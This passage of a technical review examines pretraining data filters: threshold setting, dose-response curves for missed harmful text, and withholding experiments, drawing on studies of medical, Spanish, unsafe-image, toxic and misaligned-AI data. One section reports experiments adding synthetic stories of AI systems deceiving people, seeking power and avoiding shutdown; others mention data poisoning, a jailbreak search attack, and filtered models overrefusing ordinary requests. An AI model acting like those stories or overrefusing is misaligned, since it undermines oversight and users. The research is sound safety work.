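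The stage of training also matters. Filtering became about ten times less effective when Rathi and Radford waited until 40% of the way through training to begin it. In EleutherAI's scores, most of the effect also appears early. At the end of pretraining, the WMDP average was already 37.16% without filtering and 29.47% with the term list. Testing thresholds only during annealing might save a developer money, but it would probably miss most of the effect.

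### Noisy labels

Sweeps depend on the quality of the scorer, which Rathi and Radford varied in their label-flipping experiment. Their best token classifier agreed with their reference labels on 89% of tokens. They flipped each of its decisions with probability r, which gave an error rate of

0.11 + 0.78r

For example, flipping 10% of the decisions raises the error rate from 11% to 18.8%. As the error rate rose, the compute penalty for learning medicine fell along a power law, which explains why it dropped steeply at first and then flattened.

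The experiment mixes both types of error, but misses probably caused most of this loss of suppression. If a perfect classifier had sorted 1,000 tokens, 100 of them medical, flipping 10% of its decisions would keep 10 medical tokens and remove 90 harmless ones. Most of these errors are over-removals, but losing harmless text is unlikely to help a model learn medicine. The steep start to the curve suggests that the first few misses matter most.

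This experiment doesn't measure the effect of each additional miss at a real threshold. Random flips are as likely to let through a detailed clinical passage as a borderline sentence, while a real classifier tends to miss text it has trouble recognizing. If borderline text teaches a model less medicine, the experiment overstates the effect of the misses that a small change in the threshold would add, but it could understate that effect if the classifier misses technical text in an unfamiliar style.

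### Lowering the threshold to make up for a weak scorer

Rathi and Radford argue that a developer with a poor classifier can still filter effectively by setting a very low threshold and training a larger model. Suppose a moderate threshold leaves 10 of 100 medical tokens and 870 of 900 harmless ones, while a much lower threshold leaves 1 medical token and 500 harmless ones. Moving to the lower threshold cuts the remaining medical text by 90% but the remaining harmless text by only 43%. A large enough model might still learn the harmless subjects well, but it would have too little medical text to learn much from it.

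In one study, researchers trained models of up to 521 million parameters at several filtering thresholds. With enough scale, stricter filtering brought the models closer to the goal of high loss on medical text and low loss on everything else. It also made the models worse across the board, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to accept somewhat weaker general ability.

But they used their best classifier for this experiment, so the results support using lower thresholds with larger models but are only indirect evidence that a low threshold can compensate for a weak classifier. A weak classifier may give some medical text such low scores that the developer would have to remove nearly the whole corpus to catch it. Their comparison of classifiers that each remove a fixed 20% of tokens doesn't test this either, because it never lowers the threshold for the weaker ones. With a fixed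 budget, each additional medical token that a classifier misses also means one more harmless token removed.

Developers of document filters may be less able to compensate for a weak scorer. In another experiment, Rathi and Radford trained a larger classifier on labels from a smaller, weaker one. The larger classifier outperformed the smaller one at classifying tokens but did worse at classifying documents. A strict threshold must also leave enough text to fill the training budget. Removing half of the corpus is easier when training a small model on only a fraction of it than when training a large model that would otherwise use it all.

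### What toxicity filters showed earlier

Longpre and colleagues (2024) found a trade-off when filtering toxic text. According to Rathi and Radford's summary, models trained on proportionally less toxic text were less toxic but also worse at recognizing toxicity and harder to align on toxic requests. A sweep that measured only toxic output would therefore favor a stricter threshold than a sweep that also tested recognition. Later toxicity studies reported similar problems, which raised the concern that any filter would leave a model unable to handle the subject that was filtered out.

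The medical experiments narrowed that concern. Rathi and Radford trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of their filtered models to test whether the models still represented the difference between medical and non-medical text. These classifiers did almost as well as with unfiltered models, and the gap closed as the models grew. Filtering had a larger effect on finer distinctions, and with small filtered models the classifiers were worse at telling neurology papers from papers on infectious disease.

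Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can recognize text on a filtered-out subject because it is unlike anything in the training data. Toxic text is harder to recognize this way because it uses ordinary words the model has seen in harmless contexts. If they are right, some of the toxic documents that a filter misses help the model recognize toxic text, a benefit that missed medical or weapons documents lack. A developer who copied a threshold or a cost ratio from a toxicity filter to a filter for weapons knowledge would then probably let too much through.

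## Adding harmful documents to measure the cost of misses

To measure the effect of misses separately from that of over-removals, a developer can add known harmful documents back to a filtered corpus. The developer makes several versions of the corpus with different amounts of harmful text, trains an otherwise identical model on each, and gives all the models the same tests. The filter's over-removals are the same in every version, so they can't explain differences between the models.

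Every version should have the same total number of tokens, because otherwise the models with larger doses would also train for longer. Each added document therefore replaces a harmless one. The experiment measures the damage from keeping a harmful document instead of a harmless one, which is the difference used in the four-outcome cost formula. At large doses, losing so much harmless text could itself affect the model, so the developer should also test its general ability.

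The filtered corpus already contains some misses. If the filter left 20 million tokens of harmful text and the developer adds 5 million, the model trains on 25 million. Adding a small amount therefore shows roughly how much damage a few more misses would do at the current threshold. To find out what the first 20 million tokens did, the developer would have to start from more strictly filtered data.

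### What the shape of the curve means for the next miss

Suppose 20 million missed tokens raise a model's score on a test of hazardous knowledge by 5 points. The score may have risen linearly with the amount of missed text. It may have saturated, rising most with the earliest misses. Or it may have barely changed at first, then risen steeply once the model had seen enough harmful text. This last pattern is called threshold-like, though the threshold here is an amount of harmful text, not a filter score.

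A Hill curve, which pharmacologists use to relate a drug's dose to its effect, can describe both of the bent shapes:

damage = D × mⁿ / (Kⁿ + mⁿ)

Here m is the amount of harmful text missed, D is the most damage that misses can do, K is the amount that does half that damage, and n controls the steepness. With n = 1 the curve starts flattening immediately, and as n increases it becomes more like a threshold. The table gives the marginal damage, in points per million extra tokens missed, for a straight line and for two Hill curves with D = 10 points and K = 20 million tokens.

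| Harmful tokens already missed | Straight line | Saturating (n = 1) | Threshold-like (n = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 5 million | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| 20 million | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| 180 million | 0.25 | 0.005 | Almost 0 |

All three curves reach 5 points at 20 million tokens, so a developer who tested only that dose couldn't tell them apart, even though they lead to different filter thresholds. If removing a million harmless tokens does 0.005 points of damage in the same unit, the marginal-cost formula gives a threshold of about 2% for the straight line, 4% for the saturating curve and 1% for the threshold-like one.

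If the curve is a straight line, the developer can use one fixed cost per miss at any threshold. If it saturates, as in the earlier worked example, the developer may have to choose between a much stricter filter and a looser one. If it is threshold-like, the aim is to keep the amount of missed text safely below the steep part, and filtering far more strictly than that achieves little.

A Hill curve with an unknown starting score has four numbers to estimate, so the developer needs at least five doses to check whether it fits. Some doses should be close to the amount of harmful text the real filter misses. Several training runs with no added harmful text would show how much scores vary by chance.

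### Random misses in a two-language corpus

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used Spanish as the unwanted subject. They trained models of 64 million parameters on about 1.2 billion tokens of simple children's stories in English and their Spanish translations. Because they knew the language of every story, they could set the miss rate exactly by leaving a chosen share of the Spanish stories unlabeled. The simulated filter removed only the labeled ones. Leaving 1% unlabeled simulated a filter that catches 99% of the unwanted text, and it left about 7 million Spanish tokens in the training data.

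Shilov and colleagues plot the losses at each share but don't list them. With filtering, the loss on Spanish text dropped quickly as soon as a few Spanish stories got through, which means the model had begun to learn the language. This looks like a saturating curve, consistent with the steep start that Rathi and Radford found when they flipped labels. Shilov and colleagues didn't hold the total number of tokens fixed, but 7 million extra tokens lengthened training by less than 2%, too little to explain the drop.

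The steep start may be weaker evidence of what the model can do. As Shilov and colleagues point out, a model that knows almost nothing can lower its loss with much less training than a model that already predicts text well. A few Spanish stories may teach the model common words, which lowers the loss a lot, without teaching it to write a paragraph. Measured by capability, the damage could therefore appear only past a threshold, even when the loss saturates.

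They designed a training method, selective gradient masking, to tolerate misses. It reserves one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 hidden units in each layer for the unwanted subject, in this case Spanish. Labeled Spanish text can change only the reserved part, which the developer sets to zero after training. Unlabeled Spanish text (the misses) can change the whole network, but in practice it mostly changes the part that already handles Spanish, so deleting that part removes much of what the network learned from the misses.

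To measure how much Spanish remained, they ran what is nearly an injection experiment. They trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish, and used the results to convert any Spanish loss into an equivalent number of Spanish tokens. A model trained with masking on 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens had the same Spanish loss as an ordinary model trained on 965,000. Each missed token therefore had about 1/150 the effect of a token that gets past an ordinary filter. For the largest model, this ratio stayed between 1/200 and 1/50 at miss rates of up to 40%.

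The harm from a miss therefore depends on the training method as well as on the document. A developer who uses masking could accept a higher miss rate, though masking also makes training less efficient. When Shilov and colleagues used it to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, the model learned general subjects about as well as an ordinary model trained with 5% less compute.

They also varied the miss rate and the over-removal rate independently across a grid of settings. In principle, such a grid can separate the costs of the two errors, which a threshold sweep can't do. But they published only the difference between masking and filtering at each setting, so a reader can't recover the cost of either error for filtering alone.

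### Unsafe images at increasing doses

The most complete dose experiment is on image generators. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained 1.2-billion-parameter text-to-image models, varying the share of unsafe images in the training data from 0% to 9.6% while keeping the number of training steps fixed. They generated 10,000 images with each model, using 1,000 ordinary prompts and 9,000 adversarial ones written to elicit unsafe content, and an automatic classifier judged the images. The table covers the models trained on about 8 million images.

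| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe outputs | Rise for each added percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 3.3 points |
| 5% | 25.5% | 1.3 points |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.2 points |

In the last step, each added unsafe image does only about a sixteenth as much damage as in the first. Friedrich and colleagues fitted a Hill curve and found that a dose of 1.2%, the natural share in their data, did half of the maximum damage. That dose is probably too low, because the fit included models trained on smaller corpora, which produced unsafe output at higher rates for the same dose. At 1.2%, the curve gives an unsafe output rate of about 21.9%, while the full-size model's rate was 20.6%. They also report that the curve correctly predicted the result for a model they trained later with 9.6% unsafe images, but the fit already included another model at that dose.

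The flat part of the curve may understate the harm from missed documents. The corpus contained only 96,000 unsafe images, so Friedrich and colleagues duplicated them to reach the two highest doses. Each training run processed 25.6 million images, so the model saw each unsafe image about 3 times at a dose of 1.2% and about 26 times at 9.6%. A filter that misses more documents usually lets through new ones, which might do more damage than repeats.

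An extra model trained with half of the unsafe images, a dose of 0.6%, better shows the effect of new misses. On a smaller set of prompts, the rate of unsafe outputs rose from 15.6% without unsafe images to 18.4% with half of them and 20.0% with all of them. The first half added 2.7 points and the second added 1.6. The effect of adding more unsafe images may be shrinking, but each rate has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the difference between the two increases could also be chance.

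The damage depended on the share of unsafe images, not their number. When Friedrich and colleagues put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a corpus of 1 million instead of 8 million, unsafe outputs rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. When they kept the share at 1.2% and shrank the corpus from 8 million to 1 million, the rate of unsafe outputs hardly changed. So 1,000 harmful documents injected into a small test corpus may not do the same damage as 1,000 misses in the full corpus.

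But this may not carry over to dangerous knowledge in text. Shilov and colleagues cite Souly and colleagues (2025), who planted malicious documents in training data and found that the number needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models and datasets grew. If the same holds for hazardous knowledge, a miss rate that is safe in a small corpus could be dangerous in a large one.

Some kinds of unsafe image also raised unsafe outputs more than others. At the natural dose, pictures of weapons or drugs made up 37.5% of the unsafe training images but contributed only 0.8 points of the rise in unsafe outputs. Nudity made up 27.9% and contributed 1.8 points, about three times as much relative to its share. The two highest doses also contained a different mix, because Friedrich and colleagues drew the duplicates equally from nine categories, and a single curve for all harmful content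 doesn't show either difference.

### The rate that remains at zero dose

The model trained without any of the images the classifier flagged still produced unsafe images 16.6% of the time, compared with 20.6% for the unfiltered model. The unsafe training images therefore account for only 4 points, and a developer who attributed the full 20.6% to misses would overestimate their effect by a factor of five.

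Friedrich and colleagues tested whether unsafe images that their filter had missed could explain the remainder. They rebuilt the training set from images that four different classifiers all considered safe, and the rate fell only to 13.6%. It rose to 23.1% when they used real photographs instead of computer-generated images. It fell to 9.6% when they swapped the component that interprets prompts for one trained to ignore unsafe meanings. They conclude that the model can put together unsafe images from individually safe ones. A language model might likewise combine harmless facts into a hazardous answer, and no filter threshold could prevent that without removing the harmless facts too.

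Adding harmful documents raised the measured rate of unsafe outputs only for adversarial prompts, from 18.3% at zero dose to 29.2% at the highest. With ordinary prompts, the rate was about 1% at every dose. The harm from a miss therefore depends heavily on how often the developer expects people to attack the model.

Filtering had no measurable effect on image quality. The seven main models had FID scores between 26.3 and 28.1, with no trend by dose. FID measures how far generated images are from real ones, so lower is better. Scores for matching the prompt and for human preference were also stable. But full filtering removed only 1.2% of the training images, so this result doesn't show that a much stricter filter would also preserve quality.

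Later training reduced the benefit of filtering. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned every model on about 3,000 attractive pictures, all of them safe, and every model then produced more unsafe outputs. The difference in unsafe outputs between the 0% and 1.2% doses shrank from 4.0 points to 1.3. A developer who measured the cost of misses before fine-tuning would have estimated it at about three times its final size.

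A short test run would also have been misleading. After a quarter of the training steps, the models trained with 0% and 1.2% unsafe images both produced unsafe outputs about 33% of the time. The difference between them appeared later. A second set of training runs gave final rates within 0.4 percentage points of the first.

### Stories about misaligned AI

Tice and colleagues found that filtering out discussion of AI cut misaligned choices from 45% to 31%. They also tested adding synthetic documents in which AI systems deceive people, seek power or avoid shutdown. These documents made up about 1% of the training data, or some 5.5 billion tokens.

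The added documents were written to match one set of test questions, with an average of 2,780 documents per question, and none were written for a second set. Adding them raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51% on the first set and left it at 40% on the second. The models may therefore have learned what AI systems do in particular situations without becoming more misaligned in general.

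Tice and colleagues added the documents to unfiltered data, which already contained plenty of discussion about misaligned AI, so their experiment doesn't cleanly measure how much harm misses do in a filtered corpus. If the damage levels off as such documents accumulate, adding more to unfiltered data would do little, while adding the same number to filtered data could do much more. They tested only one amount, so their results can't show how the damage changes with the number of documents added.

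They then gave every model the same post-training, which included example conversations and pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before and after this training. For the later tests, they told each model only that it was an AI assistant.

| Training data | Before, matching questions | Before, other questions | After, matching questions | After, other questions |
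|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 41.0% | 38.8% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 31.4% | 25.7% |
| Misalignment documents throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% | 19.1% |
| Misalignment documents in midtraining only | 67.2% | 59.8% | 46.8% | 41.3% |
| Misalignment documents in a final billion tokens | 73.5% | 67.9% | 47.5% | 42.6% |

After post-training, the model trained throughout on documents about misaligned AI chose misaligned actions less often than both the unfiltered model and the filtered one. The same was true with each of the three other instructions that Tice and colleagues tried. An injection experiment would therefore have shown these documents to be slightly harmful if it stopped before post-training, but beneficial if it included post-training.

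The benefit disappeared when the documents were added only late in training. Adding about 500 million tokens of them during midtraining increased misaligned choices far more than spreading 5.5 billion over all of training, and the model was still worse than the unfiltered one after post-training. For this kind of text, a miss in the annealing data may do more harm than an earlier miss, which would justify a lower threshold for the last stage.

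The model that read the documents throughout ended up *less* misaligned than the model that received only the late ones, even though it received the same 500 million tokens in midtraining and 5 billion more before that. Its rate of misaligned choices fell sharply early in midtraining, although the share of misalignment documents hadn't changed. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation. They trained one model for each setting, so the size and cause of the benefit are both uncertain.

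### When some toxic text lowers the final cost

Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target. They cite *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested the idea with toxic text. Li and colleagues trained models of about a billion parameters on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, to which they added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive language. They varied the share of 4chan posts up to 25% of the data and trained two models at each share.

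Before any further treatment, toxic data made the models more toxic. On prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups, the average toxicity of the models' text was 41.4 out of 100 with clean data and 49.5 with 10% 4chan posts. After further training to reduce toxicity, the models trained with 4chan posts were less toxic than those trained on clean data. The table shows the results for supervised fine-tuning, which uses example conversations, and DPO, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. RealToxicityPrompts is a second set of prompts that tend to draw out toxic text.

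| 4chan share | Fine-tuning, ToxiGen | DPO, ToxiGen | DPO, RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 38.9 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 33.9 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 27.5 | 13.0 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 26.9 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 29.3 | 16.0 |

With DPO, the marginal cost of toxic text was negative up to a dose of 10% or 15% and positive after that. With supervised fine-tuning, the improvement was at best about two points on either set of prompts. The cost of a miss can therefore depend on the developer's planned post-training method. If keeping some toxic text leaves the finished model less toxic than removing it, the cost formula implies that the developer should not filter that text at all.

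Li and colleagues also tried steering, which shifts a model's internal activations away from toxicity while it generates text. Strong steering lowered the ToxiGen score to 19.8 for the model trained on clean data and 2.6 for the model trained with 10% toxic data, but it also made the second model worse at predicting ordinary text. Steering the second model less strongly makes the comparison fairer, because both models then predict ordinary text about equally well. With this weaker steering, the second model scores 8.2 on ToxiGen, still much better than the clean model, but 14.3 on RealToxicityPrompts, slightly worse than the clean model's 13.3.

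They attribute the benefit to how the models represent toxicity. Simple classifiers could detect toxic text from a model's internal activations somewhat more accurately when the model had trained on 4chan posts. When a model represents toxicity more clearly, steering and post-training can suppress it more precisely.

This evidence comes from small models and openly abusive text, and the benefit appeared only after a further step to reduce toxicity. Li and colleagues kept the amount of clean text constant, so the models with more toxic text also trained on more tokens. A check on models trained on equal numbers of tokens found little change in general knowledge, but it didn't cover toxicity. The doses are also larger than most filters would leave. In the web corpora that Mendu and colleagues analyzed, toxic pages made up at most 4.1%, so the range that matters to a filter developer lies between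 the two lowest doses in the table.

The result is also a poor guide to filters for weapons knowledge. A company can train a model not to write insults it knows, and an occasional failure does limited harm. Knowledge of how to make a weapon is dangerous even in a model trained not to share it, because an attacker could recover it. Li and colleagues tested an attack that searches for text to make a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of requests to the model trained with clean data and 82% of requests to the one trained with toxic data. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% and 38.5%. The test used only 200 requests, so the 7.5-point difference could be chance, and it didn't measure how much dangerous knowledge either model had.

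### Why injected documents may misstate the cost of real misses

A developer running an injection experiment usually adds plainly harmful documents because they are easiest to find or generate. But as the developer lowers the threshold, the filter catches these documents first. The documents that a small change in threshold would let through are mostly ambiguous, such as a review article that mentions a hazardous method in passing or a forum thread with one useful reply. If the model learns less per token from these ambiguous documents than from the injected ones, the experiment overstates the marginal cost of a miss and leads the developer to set the threshold too low.

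Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment offers some evidence that ambiguous documents matter less. They trained one model without biology articles and another that also lacked articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, which were the most likely to contain leftover biology. On biology, the first performed about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 5% of the compute, and the second about as well as one trained with 4%. Removing thousands of articles that may have contained some biology therefore made the model only slightly worse at biology, although it made the model much worse at medicine and chemistry.

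The four-classifier filter for images provides similar but weaker evidence. It removed 1.15 million images (14.7% of the set) that the original filter had passed but at least one other classifier had flagged. Unsafe outputs fell by 3.0 points, or by 1.5 points when Friedrich and colleagues compared training sets of equal size. Removing the clearly unsafe 1.2% had lowered them by 4.0 points. Per percentage point of data removed, removing the disputed images reduced unsafe outputs only 1/32 to 1/16 as much as removing the clearly unsafe ones.

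Most of the disputed images were probably harmless, though. At least two of the three other classifiers had flagged only about 80,000 of them, or 1% of the set. If those images did all the damage, each was between 0.4 and 0.9 times as harmful as a clearly unsafe one. The comparison can't show whether ambiguous misses are each mildly harmful or whether a few harmful images are mixed in with many harmless ones, which a developer needs to know to calculate the marginal harm per truly harmful document.

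Synthetic documents are also often dense, with every sentence about the subject. Tice and colleagues found that short, direct documents about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations changed their models much more than long stories with virtuous AI characters did. They suggest the stories had less effect because many of their tokens describe plot and scenery, but the direct documents also resembled the test questions more closely. Either explanation would make synthetic documents look more influential than the text a filter misses.

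The experiment can also underestimate the cost of misses. A language model asked for thousands of documents on one subject will repeat itself, so the later ones may add little, and a curve fitted to them will flatten too early. Real misses also aren't a random sample of harmful text, whereas Shilov and colleagues chose at random which Spanish stories to leave unlabeled. A scorer may systematically miss one language, one format or one branch of a subject. The model would then learn that part thoroughly, but its score on a test of average knowledge would barely change.

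A developer can still use plainly harmful text as a unit of measurement, much as Shilov and colleagues converted losses into equivalent Spanish tokens. After fitting the curve, the developer trains one more model on the filtered data plus a sample of real documents from near the threshold, then uses the curve to find the amount of plainly harmful text that has the same effect. If 10 million tokens of harmful near-threshold text do as much damage as 500,000 injected tokens, each near-threshold token counts as 1/20 of an injected token, and the developer can reduce the estimated marginal cost accordingly.

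## Withholding harmless documents to measure the cost of over-removal

An injection experiment measures the effect of misses by adding harmful text. To measure the effect of over-removal, the developer keeps the harmful text fixed and varies how much harmless text is removed. People or a stronger model first check the documents the scorer flagged and pick out the harmless ones. The developer then trains one model on data that includes these documents and another on data without them. Both training sets contain the same missed harmful documents, so misses can't explain a difference between the models.

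The checking has to be accurate. If some of the documents judged harmless are harmful, the first model trains on them. Withholding the whole group would then seem to reduce hazardous knowledge, and the developer would mistakenly attribute that reduction to the loss of harmless background text.

### The random-removal control

Removing documents leaves the model with less text overall and less text of a particular kind. To separate these effects, the developer trains a third model after removing the same number of tokens at random from the harmless documents. The scores below are invented.

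| Training data | Biology score | General score |
|---|---|---|
| All harmless documents | 50.0 | 60.0 |
| Random harmless documents removed | 49.7 | 59.6 |
| Wrongly flagged documents removed | 47.2 | 59.5 |

Having less text lowers the biology score by 0.3 points and the general ability score by 0.4. Removing the wrongly flagged documents instead of random ones lowers biology by another 2.5 points but general ability by only 0.1. A developer who replaces the removed documents with other text should recover most of the loss from having less text, but may recover little of the loss from removing those particular documents.

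To test whether the subject of the flagged documents matters, the developer should match the random documents to them on more than token count. A scorer for weapons knowledge may wrongly flag mostly scientific papers, which are longer and better written than the average web page. Removing them could hurt the model because of their length and quality alone. Drawing the random documents from the same sources, with similar lengths, removes that explanation. Repeating the random draw several times, with a separate training run for each, also shows how much the model's scores vary by chance.

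None of the five projects that published their thresholds appears to have run this control, so their results on over-removal must come from comparisons in which other things also changed.

### New, repeated or matched replacement text

The measured cost also depends on what fills the gap. Suppose a million wrongly removed tokens of biology text would have added 1 point to a biology score, and a million missed harmful tokens do 10 points of damage in the same unit. The marginal-cost formula then gives a different threshold for each kind of replacement:

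| Replacement | Points it adds in biology | Net cost of the over-removal | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.00 | 9.1% |
| Another pass over retained text | 0.05 | 0.95 | 8.7% |
| New text on random subjects | 0.10 | 0.90 | 8.3% |
| New biology text | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2.0% |

A developer can reasonably remove a document with only a 2% chance of being harmful if they have good biology text to replace it, but should otherwise keep the document.

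If the developer removes random documents and replaces them with new ones, also chosen at random, the result is another sample of the same corpus. A model trained on it should differ from the original model only by chance, so the original can serve as the control.

The effect of repeating text is harder to judge from small experiments, because a small model rarely runs out of new text. A large model may have to reread the remaining text, and it probably learns less from each further pass. Rathi and Radford note that removing harmless text matters most when data is limited. An experiment that replaces the withheld documents with new text could therefore underestimate how much over-removal hurts a final model that trains on repeated text.

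Replacement text matched by topic, like the scientific documents O'Brien and colleagues added during annealing, should reduce the loss the most. But matching documents cover subjects close to the target, where the scorer is likely to have missed harmful ones. If the replacement text includes harmful documents, the two models no longer differ only in harmless text. The developer should therefore have the replacement documents checked as carefully as the withheld ones.

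### Losses in nearby subjects

Over-removals cluster in harmless subjects that share vocabulary with the target, and a single field can contain both target and harmless material. Rathi and Radford classed virology, immunology, neurology and human physiology as medical, and public health, epidemiology, psychology, childcare and non-medical genetics as harmless. A page on how an epidemic spreads should therefore stay in the training data, even though it may share most of its terms with a page on treating the disease.

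Removing a small share of a corpus can remove a large share of its text on one subject. Suppose biology makes up 3% of a corpus, and a filter wrongly removes 1% of the corpus. If four-fifths of the removed text is biology, the model loses about 27% of its biology text and 0.2% of everything else. A broad test would barely show this loss. If scores on two of MMLU's 57 subjects each fall by 5 points and the rest don't change, the average over subjects falls by less than 0.2 points.

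Glarou and Jaggi's medical filter shows the same pattern at every model size. They trained the filtered and unfiltered models for the same number of steps, so other text that had passed the filter replaced what it removed. The table gives the filtered model's loss minus the unfiltered model's, so a positive number means the filtered model is worse.

| Parameters | General text | General questions | Biology questions | Medical questions |
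|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.49 | +1.39 |
| 224 million | −0.02 | −0.10 | +0.30 | +1.24 |
| 521 million | −0.02 | +0.01 | +0.40 | +1.37 |
| 1,030 million | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 |

The loss on general text improved slightly, but that test was easy for the filtered models. Glarou and Jaggi drew its documents from those that had passed the filter, so the filtered models had trained on exactly that kind of text. For their medical test on the same corpus, they used documents above a much stricter cut, the highest-scoring 5% of tokens. Documents ranked between 5% and 20% appear in neither test. If medical documents are of average length, the precision figures for the two cuts imply that about 97% of the wrongly removed text falls in that gap. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that their tests may share the scorer's blind spots. They also used outside tests, including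 the biology questions, which revealed the decline in biology.

In an extreme case from their work on training models to be worse at medicine, the ordinary training steps and the steps against medical text shared the training algorithm's running averages. Loss on general text ended up 0.01 lower than in the unfiltered model, but loss on non-medical biology abstracts rose by 25.6, which means the model predicted them far worse than random guessing would. The damage came from training against medical text rather than from filtering, but a developer who checked only the general loss would have approved the model.

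Even within biology, the estimate of the filter's damage depended on the test. On questions, biology loss rose about a quarter to a third as much as medical loss. On ordinary text, loss on biology abstracts rose 1.29 times as much as loss on medical papers in one set of runs, and 1.41 times as much in another. The abstracts and the papers are different kinds of writing, so the two rises aren't fully comparable. Still, the choice of test could change a developer's estimate of the damage severalfold.

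Rathi and Radford found a milder effect, with their largest models losing little or no accuracy on multiple-choice biology questions. Accuracy is less sensitive than the loss that Glarou and Jaggi measured, because a model can become less sure of the right answer and still choose it. Rathi and Radford also used a language model to remove medical documents from the biology test set and non-medical ones from the medical test set, then removed individual tokens that didn't belong. Without this cleaning, a filter that worked well on medicine would have seemed to damage biology, because some of the biology texts would have been medical.

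### Biology lost with the medical text

A lower score on biology questions isn't necessarily the result of over-removal, because medical text teaches biology too. Even a perfect medical filter would remove a clinical textbook's explanations of the immune system, and the model's biology score might then drop. The cost formula counts that loss under correct removals.

The token filter that Glarou and Jaggi used for comparison offers a clue. It removes only medical words and phrases, so it should cause fewer over-removals for the same effect on medicine. If over-removal caused most of the biology loss, the token filter should have done less damage to biology for each unit of damage to medicine. It did about the same:

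| Parameters | Biology loss per unit of medical loss, document filter | Biology loss per unit of medical loss, token filter |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 224 million | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 521 million | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| 1,030 million | 0.35 | 0.33 |

Much of the biology loss may therefore have come from losing medical text. The evidence is weak because the token filter suppressed medicine about twice as strongly, the ratio may change with strength, and Glarou and Jaggi trained only one model for each setting. Token filtering did preserve biology better at the same level of medical loss in Rathi and Radford's threshold sweep, which measured loss on papers instead of questions.

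A withholding experiment could settle this. The developer would remove all the medical documents from every version of the corpus and vary only the wrongly flagged biology text. Any biology loss that remained after restoring that text would come from removing the medical documents, and changing the threshold or the scorer could not prevent it.

Later training may also repair some of the damage. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model with a billion parameters matched the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers after about 100,000 tokens of further training on such papers, compared with roughly 20 billion tokens of pretraining. A similarly small amount of carefully checked biology text might restore a model's knowledge of biology. But a model can lower its loss on papers partly by picking up their style, so its answers to questions may recover more slowly. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer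 could filter broadly, then train a version for trusted users on the removed text that has both harmless and harmful uses. If a developer plans such a step, an estimate of the damage made straight after pretraining will be too high.

### Dialects and text about minorities

Toxicity filters raised a similar concern, about losing text from certain groups of people rather than on certain subjects. Rathi and Radford cite a 2021 paper by Xu and colleagues, *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. Welbl and colleagues published *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* the same year. A toxicity scorer can make much the same mistake as a medical one. If it has learned that certain words signal abuse, it may flag harmless posts in a dialect that uses those words casually, or an account by someone who was the target of them.

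An average score can hide this loss even more easily than a loss in biology, because most general benchmarks use standard English. If a dialect makes up 0.5% of a corpus and a filter wrongly removes 40% of the dialect's text, that is only 0.2% of the corpus, and a model trained on the rest may score the same on every standard test as one trained on the full corpus. To find the damage, the developer has to measure the model's test loss on unfiltered, held-out text in that dialect. Random posts from the same websites make a better control than random web pages, since forum posts differ from encyclopedia articles in many ways besides dialect.

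Withholding a document in a small dialect could also do more damage than withholding one on biology, because a corpus may contain little other text in that dialect to replace it.

### Refusing ordinary requests

Filtering can also make a model harder to control. A developer might want a model to refuse medical questions and answer everything else, and Rathi and Radford tested whether filtered models could learn to do this. They further trained their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models on two sets of prompts. They paired questions from HealthSearchQA, a collection of commonly searched medical questions, with one-sentence refusals, and non-medical prompts from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, with normal answers. They then had Claude Sonnet 4 judge which of the models' answers to new prompts from both sets were refusals. They repeated the refusal training with three random seeds.

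| Pretraining data | Refusals of medical questions | Refusals of ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Medical tokens replaced by a placeholder | Twice the unfiltered model's rate | No notable increase |
| Medical tokens visible, but with their loss masked | Slightly below the unfiltered model's rate | None |
| Medical documents removed | Only slightly above its own rate for ordinary requests | Nearly as often as medical questions |

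Rathi and Radford's explanation is that a model that has never seen medical words only needs to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. The other results fit this explanation. With loss masking, the model still sees medical words as context, so they aren't entirely unfamiliar. A document filter leaves scattered medical words in the documents it keeps, so the model trained on them may have had no clear boundary to learn.

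Over-removal is another possible cause. The filter also removed the non-medical half of the text in the flagged documents, which could make some ordinary requests unfamiliar to the model. The experiment can't separate the effect of this loss from the effect of the medical words left behind. Restoring only the harmless parts of the removed documents and repeating the refusal training would show how much each contributes.

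The problem also depended on how Rathi and Radford trained the refusals. When they taught the models to output a single special marker instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model refused few ordinary requests and did only slightly worse than the unfiltered model on medical requests. Refusing with a sentence is closer to what chatbots normally do, but the difference suggests that a developer might fix the problem without changing the filter.

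In small models, token filtering blurred the distinction between neurology and infectious disease more than document filtering did. Rathi and Radford conclude that filtering doesn't allow fine control over several unwanted subjects at once. A developer who removed two branches of medicine would have trouble getting the model to refuse questions about one and discuss the other.

### Masking the loss on flagged documents

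A developer can leave documents in the training batches and mask their loss instead of removing them, as Minder and colleagues did for their filtered model. The filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same batches in the same order, which removed one source of chance differences. The filtered model learned from about 472 billion tokens and the unfiltered one from 500 billion.

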